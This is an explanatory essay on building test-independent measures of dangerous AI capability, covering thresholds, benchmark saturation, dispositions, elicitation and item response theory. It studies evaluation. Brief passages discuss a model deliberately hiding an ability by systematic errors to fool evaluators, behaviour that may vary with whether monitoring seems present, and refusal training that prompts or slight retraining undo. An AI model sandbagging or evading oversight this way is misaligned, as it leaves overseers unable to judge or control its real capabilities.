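# Measuring dangerous AI capability independently of any one test

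## Why a test score is not yet a measure of capability

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and some government bodies, test those systems before release for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that would let a system, or a person using it, cause severe harm. Examples include breaking into protected computer networks and guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Testers want to know whether a system has such a capability and how much of it, but they observe only a score on the test they chose, such as the number of questions answered correctly or tasks finished. An evaluation-independent measure would close this gap between score and capability, because its value for a given system would stay the same, within error, whichever sound test the testers used and whichever other systems took it.

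An evaluation is the whole procedure of testing a system, from the tasks and instructions to the scoring and reporting. The funder Open Philanthropy uses the word this way in its 2025 call for research on the subject. A benchmark is only a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Testers can use the same benchmark in many different evaluations, because one may give the system a web browser and hours to work while another gives it neither.

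Vulnerability research is the work of finding security weaknesses in software. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes an obvious way to test whether a system can do it. The evaluator gives the system code that contains a flaw. The system can reach a hidden piece of text by exploiting the flaw, and it passes if it submits that text. Capture-the-flag security competitions work the same way, with the hidden text as the flag.

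If the system passes, it may have reproduced the solution from memory because the task was in its training data. If it could search the internet, it may have looked up a flaw that somebody else had already found. In either case, the evaluator has learned something about the system's ability to exploit known flaws but nothing about its ability to find new ones. Cutting off the internet removes the second possibility, but as Gekker and colleagues point out, the test then no longer resembles a real attack, since real attackers are online.

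Psychologists have dealt with this problem for a century, and evaluators have borrowed their vocabulary. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a criterion, which a tester can observe directly, from a construct, which a tester can only infer from several indicators. The number of flags a system captures from a given list is a criterion, while skill at vulnerability research is a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support treating the criterion as a measure of the construct. On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation of the score, so the same score can support one claim well and another badly. In the paper's example, a system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is decent evidence that it can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about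 mathematics like a human expert. Likewise, capturing fifteen flags out of twenty is good evidence that a system will solve other contest problems of the same type, but much poorer evidence that it can find an unknown flaw in a bank's defences.

Low scores need as much justification as high ones. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, write that developers typically use these evaluations to argue that a system lacks the ability to do harm and so needs no special safeguards. That argument works only if the system would have scored well had it been able to. Hence the importance of elicitation, the effort to get a system to show its best performance through instructions, tools or further training. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment by Glazunov and Brand (2024), who raised performance on the security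 benchmark CyberSecEval 2 by up to twenty times by letting the model use tools and reason step by step, among other techniques. An evaluator who had stopped at the original score would have badly underestimated what an attacker could get out of the same model. How much elicitation is enough, Shah and colleagues leave as an open question, because some further improvement is always possible. (The question has a philosophical side too, if a capability is a disposition, a property that consists in what a thing would do under given conditions.)

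### Rules about abilities, evidence in scores

These difficulties matter more because developers have promised to act when a system reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that they name in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies of this kind by mid-2024. Open Philanthropy explains that these policies are appealing because people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what a developer should do if a system reaches a certain level. That agreement depends on somebody being able to tell when a system has reached that level.

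OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a Critical level for cybersecurity. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) paraphrases it, a model reaches this level if, with little or no human guidance, it can discover unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. In August 2026, OpenAI said its model Astra had performed strongly enough in preliminary evaluations that the company "cannot rule out" this level. On 1 September, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that, after gathering more evidence, it now believed Astra met the threshold. It said that, given suitable tools and access, the model could discover new flaws and work out how to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a human directing each step.

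This rule is also about vulnerability research, and it has consequences. It describes an ability without naming a test. It doesn't define how many systems count as "many" or which defences count as "good", so OpenAI had to judge whether its results met the description. The wording may also change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was revising the whole document.

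TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI*, an Italian news report, gives OpenAI's own scores on capture-the-flag tests as 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI was then planning as if each new model might reach High, the capability level below Critical. A model at High could be able to develop exploits for unknown flaws or support sophisticated intrusions, but neither score shows at what percentage that ability begins. Without a rule for converting scores into capability levels, OpenAI's approach was sensible.

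Anthropic's thresholds raise the same problem. In the version in force in 2025, one threshold was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, scored Anthropic 25% for defining its thresholds quantitatively. It found only one quantitative threshold, for the automation of AI research, and no indication of how the company would measure it. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its newer CB-2 threshold concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed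 CB-2. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the system than without it. Both statements may well be true, but to check them an outsider needs to know how much uplift separates a "significant" amount from the amount that crosses CB-2.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that capability thresholds "may be fairly abstract". Their example is a system that can help an amateur build a bioweapon that "meaningfully" increases the amateur's ability to cause severe harm. Before anyone can design a test, somebody has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which weapons are in scope. Testers also cannot let amateurs build the weapon, so they need a substitute, such as a multiple-choice test about synthesising a pathogen. The developer then maps the threshold to a particular score on that substitute.

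Gekker and colleagues at the evaluation company Pattern Labs recommend settling that mapping before the test. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of a system that might help software developers at a power plant or similar site attack it from within. These insiders can already program and know the site, so the ability to worry about is moving from machine to machine inside the network, rather than general coding skill. A possible threshold is producing code that does this and that standard security products would very likely miss.

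In their account, a good threshold is convenient to measure, corresponds closely to the threat, and is clear enough for experts to agree on whether a system has passed it. It is hard to meet all three conditions at once. For vulnerability discovery, they mention a test score, a count of flaws found from a given list, or "high-school level" performance as possible thresholds. Experts can easily agree on a score or a count, but either one treats a single list of flaws as a measure of the whole ability. "High-school level" avoids that problem, but experts could disagree about whether a system has reached it.

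### What happens to a rule that names one benchmark

A legislator might accept that drawback for the sake of clarity and write a benchmark score into the rule. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act already refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk. But benchmarks do not last, and two well-known ones failed in 2026, in different ways.

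SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems from open-source software, and for a time it was the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, the 27.6% of the set that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole benchmark, though the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the rest of the set because the auditors picked problems that models tended to fail. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Flawed test cases lower a competent system's score, while leaked problems raise the score of any system that remembers them, so a rule triggered by a score of, say, 80%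 would not have corresponded to any particular level of skill.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, which means that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish strong systems. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because Epoch corrected the benchmark and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems in between.

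Neither benchmark tests for anything dangerous, but those that do are open to the same problems. Open Philanthropy observed in early 2025 that one model already matched or beat human experts in two of the five categories of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark that government institutes had used in pre-release testing. It also said that Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, measures a precursor of catastrophic cyber ability and does not directly test whether a system can discover the most valuable unknown flaws. The evaluation organisation METR has also hit a ceiling in its own suite of long tasks.

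The usual remedy is a harder benchmark, but a regulator whose rule set a threshold of 75% on the old one then needs to know which score on the new one marks the same ability. Nobody can work that out without a scale that covers both. This is a large part of why funders and evaluators have asked for a science of evaluation as well as more tests. Open Philanthropy judged that evaluations were not on track for their role in policy, and offered grants, typically of $0.2 million to $5 million, for better benchmarks, research on how capabilities relate to one another, and ways to give outside testers access. It wanted tests whose results could establish that a serious risk is present, whereas most existing tests could at best suggest that it is absent. Gekker and colleagues add that errors in either direction do harm. A missed capability can lead to a dangerous release, while a test that is too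 strict holds back useful systems and makes people more likely to ignore the next warning.

### What independence would require

"Evaluation-independent" contains several demands, and a measure can meet one of them while failing another.

The mildest requirement is that the value should not depend on any single benchmark. If two laboratories each build their own set of vulnerability tasks of the same general form, they should get the same figure for the same system after adjusting for task difficulty.

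Keeping a measure consistent is harder when the test design changes. Shah and colleagues list several designs: multiple-choice questions, free answers that a person marks, tasks that the system carries out by itself, and trials in which people attempt something difficult with the system's help. A system might know every technique in the security textbooks and still lose track of what it is doing halfway through a long intrusion. If its results then differ between a written test and a simulated attack, the measure may be poor, or "cyber capability" may be two separate abilities.

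The value should also not depend on which other systems were tested. A ranking fails this requirement because a system in first place drops to second when a better one is added, even though the first system hasn't changed. Any scale that takes its zero point or unit from the group of systems tested also fails.

An average over ten multiple-choice benchmarks does not depend on any single benchmark, but it may be a poor measure of a model's ability to carry out autonomous attacks. The number of flags a model captures from a fixed list of challenges is unaffected by how other systems perform, but it still depends on which challenges are on the list.

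Measuring capability independently of any one test still requires tests. The nearest thing to an exception is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next small piece of a text, on average. A lower value means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it as a shared measure for the industry. It requires no list of tasks, but it does require a text, and developers use different ones. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, and that it misses the large gains from letting a model reason before it answers. Two systems with equal perplexity could therefore differ a good deal at vulnerability research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes it as a good candidate for one tracking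 measure, which seems about right.

A measure that met all the demands would let an official write a threshold once and keep it even as benchmarks were replaced. She could compare systems from rival companies even if different people had tested them with different tasks. If the measure had a margin of error, evaluators could replace "cannot rule out" with an estimate of how likely it is that a system has crossed the threshold, and developers could see a system approaching it in time to prepare safeguards. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits that they will not cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better, which would require a measure that every company interprets in the same way. Where to set the threshold would remain a separate decision, because the harm that a given level of ability can do also depends on who has access to the system and how good the defences are.

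## What a capability is, apart from the tests for it

A measure that gives the same value across different tests has to measure something other than a test result. One candidate is a disposition. A wine glass sitting untouched in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if somebody struck it hard enough. Nobody can see fragility the way they can see that an apple is red, because fragility concerns what would happen under conditions that may never arise. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that AI capabilities are dispositions too. On their account, a system's mathematical capability is how it would do on problems of varying difficulty, and its benchmark score only shows how it did on some of them.

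### Success as a function of what the task demands

They write a disposition as a conditional probability:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving the right answer. π stands for the properties of the context that affect whether the behaviour occurs, and θ stands for the relevant underlying properties of the system. The expression is the probability of the behaviour, given that context and system. To measure the disposition, an evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π, and records how often v occurs.

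In their arithmetic example, the relevant parts of π might be the number of steps in a problem, the number of digits in each number and the amount of carrying. If a system gets nearly every problem right up to six steps and almost none beyond nine, while extra digits lower its success rate only gradually, that whole pattern is its capability. An evaluator who needs a single score can take one from the pattern, such as the largest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds. For cyberattacks, they suggest that π might include how many exploits the attacker has to chain together, how novel the vulnerability is, and how much specialist knowledge the attack requires.

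Treating capabilities as dispositions involves three commitments, which Voudouris and colleagues borrow from philosophers. The first is that dispositions have a causal basis, meaning that something about the system and something about the context jointly produce the behaviour. The second is that dispositions come in degrees. The third is that it must be possible to compare two systems even if nobody has ever tested them in identical contexts. The first commitment does not require evaluators to understand the cause. They can find the difficulty at which a model starts to fail without understanding its inner workings, just as an engineer can find the force at which a glass breaks without knowing why glass breaks.

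When one benchmark replaces another, a regulator needs to compare their results, and that requires a common unit. If one laboratory breaks a glass with a force of 5 newtons and another finds that a different glass survives 8 newtons, we can conclude that the second glass is tougher only because both laboratories measure force in newtons. Evaluators have no such unit for the difficulty of a cyberattack. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features of security tasks, or even of mathematical problems, make them hard for language models.

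They compare current practice to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of how heat makes liquids expand. The tester collects some crude indicators: a piece of chocolate, two people's hands, and a few glass tubes of unknown liquid, each with a single mark. Each one is dipped in the tea, and a test is positive if the chocolate melts, the person flinches, or the liquid passes the mark. Five of the eight tests come out positive, so the tester reports the tea's temperature as 62.5%.

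This number carries some information, because hotter tea sets off more of the indicators. But if we add two more tubes with marks that the liquid easily passes, the score for the same cup of tea rises to seven out of ten, or 70%. Once the tea is hot enough to set off every indicator, making it hotter doesn't change the score. A model's score of 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, has the same defects. The comparison slightly understates what benchmarks can measure, since a score on a random sample from a well-defined population of problems does estimate the success rate in that population. But many benchmarks aren't built from such a sample. Voudouris and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than a quarter of which had tasks chosen by convenience.

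A propensity is a disposition but not a capability. It is a system's tendency to do something when it has an incentive to. Its probability has the same form as a capability's, but the relevant parts of π are incentives. Whether a model gives out forbidden instructions may depend on how urgent the user's need seems, whether the user offers a moral justification, and whether anyone seems to be monitoring the conversation. None of these makes the instructions harder to write. A system can therefore be very capable of something and have little propensity to do it. A harmful act requires both, so testers can't tell from a low rate of harmful acts which one is missing.

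Voudouris and colleagues propose measuring a capability in four steps. For vulnerability research, the steps might go as follows. The evaluators first specify exactly which system they are measuring. They then hypothesize what makes a flaw hard to find, perhaps the size of the program and how little the flaw resembles published ones. Next, they rate every task on those features before any system attempts it. Finally, they run the system many times on tasks across the whole range of ratings and map how its success rate changes.

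The ratings have to come before the results because otherwise "difficult" just means "the systems failed it", and they make the same complaint about most uses of item response theory in AI. For the last step they point to several statistical methods, including the one in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023). This method infers a system's level on several abilities at once from the demands of the tasks and the system's pattern of successes and failures, without needing results from a population of other systems. The paper also showed that systems with similar overall performance can have very different levels of ability.

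This approach could be most useful for tasks that nobody is allowed to run, such as designing a working virus. Evaluators could vary the same demands across harmless tasks, find where the model begins to fail, and extrapolate, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking every piece. This depends on finding demands that harmless and harmful tasks share, which Voudouris and colleagues call the primary scientific challenge. Their examples are toy cases and they report no measurements, so for dangerous capabilities the approach is so far only a proposal. They find some encouragement in the history of thermometry, where people made progress even with wrong theories of heat.

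### What it is for a model to try

A model may fail a task because it cannot do it, or for another reason, such as refusing or misreading the question. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) build this distinction into their definition of a capability. They start from the old philosophical idea that a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try.

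The paper's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A single answer proves little, since he might have guessed correctly or misjudged a vase in bad light. Even if he gets a hundred right in a row, he could still lack the ability. He might have memorised those particular vases, or he might be sorting them by wear in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the fakes.

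A model can score well on a test by using shallow rules or by memorising the test data. Harding and Sharadin describe work on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on three rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer, its performance fell. GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard dataset on cause and effect.

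Their definition is roughly that a model can do X if there are background conditions, such as a prompt and a method for choosing its words, under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries to. They count a model as trying to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. This doesn't require the model to have a will or intentions, and they say the definition doesn't depend on the word "trying".

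They offer a behavioural test for whether a model is trying. The model's output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. But it still answers 57 if the user changes 23 to 24, so it wasn't adding. An evaluator following their procedure runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs on which the model wasn't trying, and calculates the success rate on the rest. If few outputs remain, the conclusion is weak.

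Harding and Sharadin list several limits of this test. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there is almost nothing irrelevant to vary. Behaviour alone also can't distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same outputs, and they expect evaluators will sometimes have to look inside the model.

Dangerous capabilities pose a further problem because a model may hide them. For example, a model could hide its skill at arithmetic by adding one to every sum. Its answer would change when the numbers change and stay the same when the wording changes, so by the behavioural test it is trying to add. Every answer would be wrong, though, so an evaluator following the procedure would conclude that it can't add. The definition handles this case better than the test, because "adding, and then adding one more" explains the outputs better than "adding" does.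 But the evaluator has to think of that explanation, and a model that made less regular mistakes would be much harder to catch.

The account does explain refusals well. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers, partly to make them refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries, rather than what it could do if it tried. The training makes only small changes to the model, a little further training undoes it, and clever prompts get round it. So a model that refuses every question about explosives may be as capable of answering them as it was before the training.

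If the training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try, most people would say the ability had gone. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin concede that this is a problem for their account. It is a version of a classic objection to the "if she tried" analysis of human abilities. Their possible repair is to ask whether some other action, practically available to the model, would lead it to do X. Philosophers still disagree about whether this repair works for people. For present models the case remains hypothetical, because further training can bring the behaviour back.

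### Which system has the capability

"The model" can mean the bare network of trained parameters, that network with a harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions), or the product that customers use, with filters that block dangerous answers. Voudouris and colleagues compare the filtered product to a fragile glass in a protective box. The glass is still fragile, but the glass and box together are not, so dropping the box tests the pair rather than the glass alone. The problem is worse in trials where people attempt something dangerous with a model's help, because the outcome may depend more on the people's skills and motivation than on the model.

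Harding and Sharadin treat the bare network as the model and everything else as background conditions. They regard this choice as largely a convention, but hold that it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model if it stays fixed in every evaluation. On this view, a harness that chains many calls to a model in complex ways is better seen as creating a new system. They also distinguish a model's general abilities from its abilities in a particular deployment. For example, a model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability to write malware but cannot do so as deployed.

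Voudouris and colleagues think that no single choice of system to measure is right for every purpose, though they want safety evaluations to examine the base model more thoroughly. The companies' statements already differ in which system they describe. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 concerned the model without safeguards, while OpenAI's finding about Astra concerned the model with suitable tools and access. For a threshold, the sensible system to measure seems to depend on who could get access to what. If thieves might copy the parameters, a filter offers no protection, so the system to measure is the bare model with whatever tools the thieves would add. If outsiders can only reach the product, the product matters too, although someone who tries hard enough can still get past its safeguards.

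Fixing the subject also affects how evaluators should compare two models. Harding and Sharadin would compare each model under the conditions in which it does best, rather than give both the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back, just as a dim room would handicap one vase expert more than another. They again require that the model be trying to do the task, to rule out prompts that contain the answer. A measure of capability that is independent of the test therefore has to let conditions vary from model to model, and somebody has to search for the best conditions for each.

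### Lower bounds and elicitation budgets

If a capability is whatever a model would reliably do under some set of conditions, then finding one such set proves that the model has it, provided the evaluator has ruled out memorised answers and lucky guesses. Repeated failures don't prove that the model lacks it, because it might still succeed under conditions nobody has tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a system can do, but not upper bounds. This is a problem for developers, whose safety arguments mostly need an upper bound. The twentyfold improvement that Glazunov and Brand got from better tools and prompts shows how much a first result can understate what a model can do.

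Adding a budget to the claim that a model lacks a capability makes the claim easier to test. No amount of testing can establish that a model cannot find new flaws in well-defended software, but a single team could refute the claim that no team with a month and $100,000 to spend can get the model to find such flaws in more than 1% of attempts. Harding and Sharadin suggest one such budget in passing, the amount of computing needed to bring out a capability by further training. If that amount is very small compared with what the original training took, the model probably had the capability already. If it is large, the evaluators may have taught the model something new. Harding and Sharadin see no sharp line between the two cases.

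*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper about how training improves models' reasoning, gives a formal definition along these lines. It sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a limit on compute. A task is out of reach if that probability is practically zero. The model reliably has the capability if the probability is at least a chosen threshold, δ, which rules out lucky guesses.

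But the right value of δ depends on the harm. A model that produces a working exploit in only 2% of attempts is unreliable, but an attacker who can check each result and try a hundred times has about an 87% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, a single success may be cause for concern.

Specifying a budget makes a claim about a model's abilities testable, but failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the budget couldn't bring it out. A team that spends its $100,000 and finds nothing has shown only what that team could do, and a more skilled team might have done better with the same money. Evaluators can check their methods on models with deliberately planted abilities. The same budget also brings out more over time, because people discover better prompts and build better harnesses after a model's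 release. A claim about what a budget can bring out should therefore carry a date, and developers should expect to test again.

### The same answers under different theories

Once evaluators have settled on the subject and the budget, they still have to infer capability from right and wrong answers. People who agree that a benchmark score is not a capability do this in different ways. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), written for engineers, defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. This definition is useful for deciding what to train next, but unlike the dispositional account, it includes no claim about causes.

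Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation rests on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. They describe five theories that psychologists and educators developed for people. The simplest treats a test score as the true score plus random error, so capability is just average performance. Item response theory infers a hidden ability and gives more credit for success on harder questions. A cognitive diagnostic model breaks ability into separate skills and specifies which skills each question needs. A Bayesian network adds links between the skills, so weakness in one can explain weakness in another. The fifth also uses the time taken to answer, which for an AI system may reflect little more than its hardware's speed.

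They fitted the first four to the same kind of data, from seven small open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The models answered questions from eight tasks, such as choosing the longer of two words, spotting sarcasm and picking a similar film. Each question came in 20 wordings.

Average scores and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But equal scores could mean different abilities. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on the sarcasm task as on a task about word categories, and item response theory gave it a lower ability on sarcasm, because the questions about categories were harder. ("Harder" here means harder for these seven models.)

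The two theories of separate skills differed more seriously. The AI models did badly at recommending films, which Jo and Wilson had listed as a task that needs social reasoning. The diagnostic model could explain this only by giving the AI models lower scores for social reasoning. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge as a skill, attributed much of the poor performance to it, and gave them markedly higher scores for social reasoning. The difference came from the researchers' diagram of which skills each task depends on.

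This could matter for a dangerous capability. If a model fails at simulated break-ins, the cause might be a lack of skill at writing exploits in one diagram and poor planning in another. A better harness could fix poor planning within weeks, so an official should worry much more about the second explanation.

The experiment also undermined an assumption that all these theories share, that errors are random and cancel out. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by as much as 15 percentage points, in either direction. On a task about causation, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model scored higher than the 4-billion-parameter one on the original wording but lower on average over the rewordings. For two larger models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the gaps on the film task were smaller, up to about 8 points. None of these models is near today's frontier and none of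 the tasks is dangerous, so the effect sizes may not carry over. But the way the theories disagreed doesn't depend on the models being small.

Jo and Wilson, who don't claim that any one theory is correct, ask evaluators to publish an Evaluation Card that answers four questions. What is a higher score supposed to mean? Do the tasks draw on distinct skills, and which ones? Which sources of variation, such as wording or sampling settings, did the evaluators average over, and which did they hold fixed? Do the conclusions still hold under another plausible theory?

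Jo and Wilson also consider the view that none of this matters so long as a score predicts real-world outcomes. That view has much in its favor when the outcomes are frequent, as with user complaints or failed software updates. They accept that scores should ultimately be judged against real outcomes, but reply that an explicit theory helps to show what a score is predicting. This reply is stronger than they suggest when the harms are catastrophic. A developer can't wait for several engineered pandemics to check which score predicted them, so it has to rely on some theory of what its tests measure, and it may as well make that theory explicit.

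## One ability score estimated from many benchmarks

Item response theory is the theory of capability that evaluators have taken furthest towards a single scale. Examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams, some harder than others. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability P that a system succeeds at a task:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's latent ability, which the analyst infers from successes and failures, and b is the difficulty of the task. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them, θ − b. It is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is higher by 1, and 95% when ability is higher by 3.

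The Rasch model assumes that every task is equally good at telling strong systems from weak ones. The two-parameter version drops this assumption and gives each task a slope, a:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a steep slope, the chance of success climbs from low to high over a narrow range of ability. Analysts also apply the formula to whole benchmarks, taking P as the expected score. The slope then depends largely on how much the tasks vary in difficulty, because scores on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks rise gradually over a wide range of ability.

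### From scores to ability

Suppose there are two benchmarks, an easy one with b = 0 and a hard one with b = 2, and both have a slope of 1. A system with θ = 1 will score 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. An evaluator who sees only the scores can work backwards by rearranging the formula:

θ = b + (1/a) × ln(P / (1 − P))

For the easy benchmark, ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, so θ = 0 + 1 = 1. For the hard one, ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, so θ = 2 − 1 = 1. The scores differ by 46 percentage points but give the same ability estimate, as they should if the measure is independent of the evaluation.

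Now suppose that the system scores 50% on the hard benchmark. Since ln(1) = 0, this score implies θ = 2, while the easy benchmark still implies θ = 1. The estimates may disagree because some of the hard tasks were in the system's training data, or because the two benchmarks draw on different abilities. A program that fits a single ability to both scores won't flag the disagreement by itself. If it minimises the squared errors, it will return θ ≈ 1.75, which predicts 85% on the easy benchmark and 44% on the hard one. The system got neither score, but the evaluator has to compare predicted and actual scores to notice the problem.

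Multiple-choice tests need a third parameter, c, for the chance of guessing correctly:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Accounting for guessing can change the ability estimate a lot. If the hard benchmark offers four options per question, random guessing scores about 25%, so a score of 27% implies an ability of about −1.6 instead of 1.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or its unit. If we add 100 to the system's ability and to both difficulties, every gap stays the same, and so does every prediction. We can also multiply abilities and difficulties by 10 without changing the predictions, as long as we divide the slopes by 10. For example, a system at θ = 1 facing a difficulty of 2 with a slope of 1 has a 27% chance of success. Multiplying by 10 and then adding 100 puts the system at θ = 110 and the difficulty at 120, with a slope of 0.1, and the chance is still 27%. We therefore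 can't call one system twice as able as another, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. We can still say that one gap in ability is twice as large as another, provided everyone uses the same formula.

### Linking benchmarks through shared systems

So far the evaluator has known the difficulties in advance. In practice, she has to estimate them from the same scores, and she can do this only if some systems have taken more than one benchmark.

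Suppose system A scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, while system B has taken only the hard one and scores 73%. The evaluator sets the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0 and assumes that both slopes are 1. A's score on the easy benchmark then implies that A has an ability of 1, and its score on the hard benchmark implies that the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 2. Given that difficulty, B's score implies an ability of 3. The evaluator can therefore predict that B would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

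The same calculation would help a regulator whose rule refers to a benchmark that is going out of use. A threshold of 75% on the easy benchmark corresponds to an ability of about 1.1, and so to a score of about 29% on the hard one. But if system A had memorised some of the easy tasks, the error would pass into the hard benchmark's estimated difficulty, and from there into B's estimated ability and the new threshold.

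Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked 38 benchmarks in this way in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes and updates. They had 1,324 scores from 179 systems, covering fewer than a fifth of the possible pairings of system and benchmark. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others came from outside sources, whose prompts and harnesses varied. To ensure the benchmarks overlapped enough, they left out any system with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

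The estimate uses the two-parameter formula, with one ability per system and one difficulty and slope per benchmark. A computer adjusts all of these at once to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the scale's zero and unit. On this scale the original GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best available systems improved by about 0.55 units a year.

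Several checks suggest that the result doesn't depend heavily on any one benchmark. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random selection of benchmarks and fitted the rest, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale made little difference. To check whether leading developers were training for the benchmarks on which they publish scores, Ho and colleagues compared those benchmarks with the others. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the published ones, about a fifth of a year's progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight systems, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively than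 others do.

Another check undermines the idea that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in ability. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. The two curves space systems differently near the top and bottom of a benchmark, and these data can't show which spacing is right. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this depends on the choice of curve.

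The fit treats each benchmark as a unit, so splitting one into two halves of similar difficulty doubles its weight, even though no system has answered any new questions. Ho and colleagues would prefer to use results on individual questions, but many benchmarks don't release them. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any system has done well on them yet.

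### How far the values move

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version of the index, which is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty. A system needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near the extremes contain little information. Epoch now fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two systems therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other system describes its position relative to them.

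On this scale, a benchmark's slope affects the score a system should get. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A system at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a system at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A simple average of the two benchmarks would not account for the difference in slope.

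Epoch fits all the data together, so new results can change a system's score even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly added benchmarks would count toward the index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gave OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3, and a later Epoch AI table lists it at 142.7. GPT-5.5 Pro appears at 161.3 in one edition and 161.7 in another.

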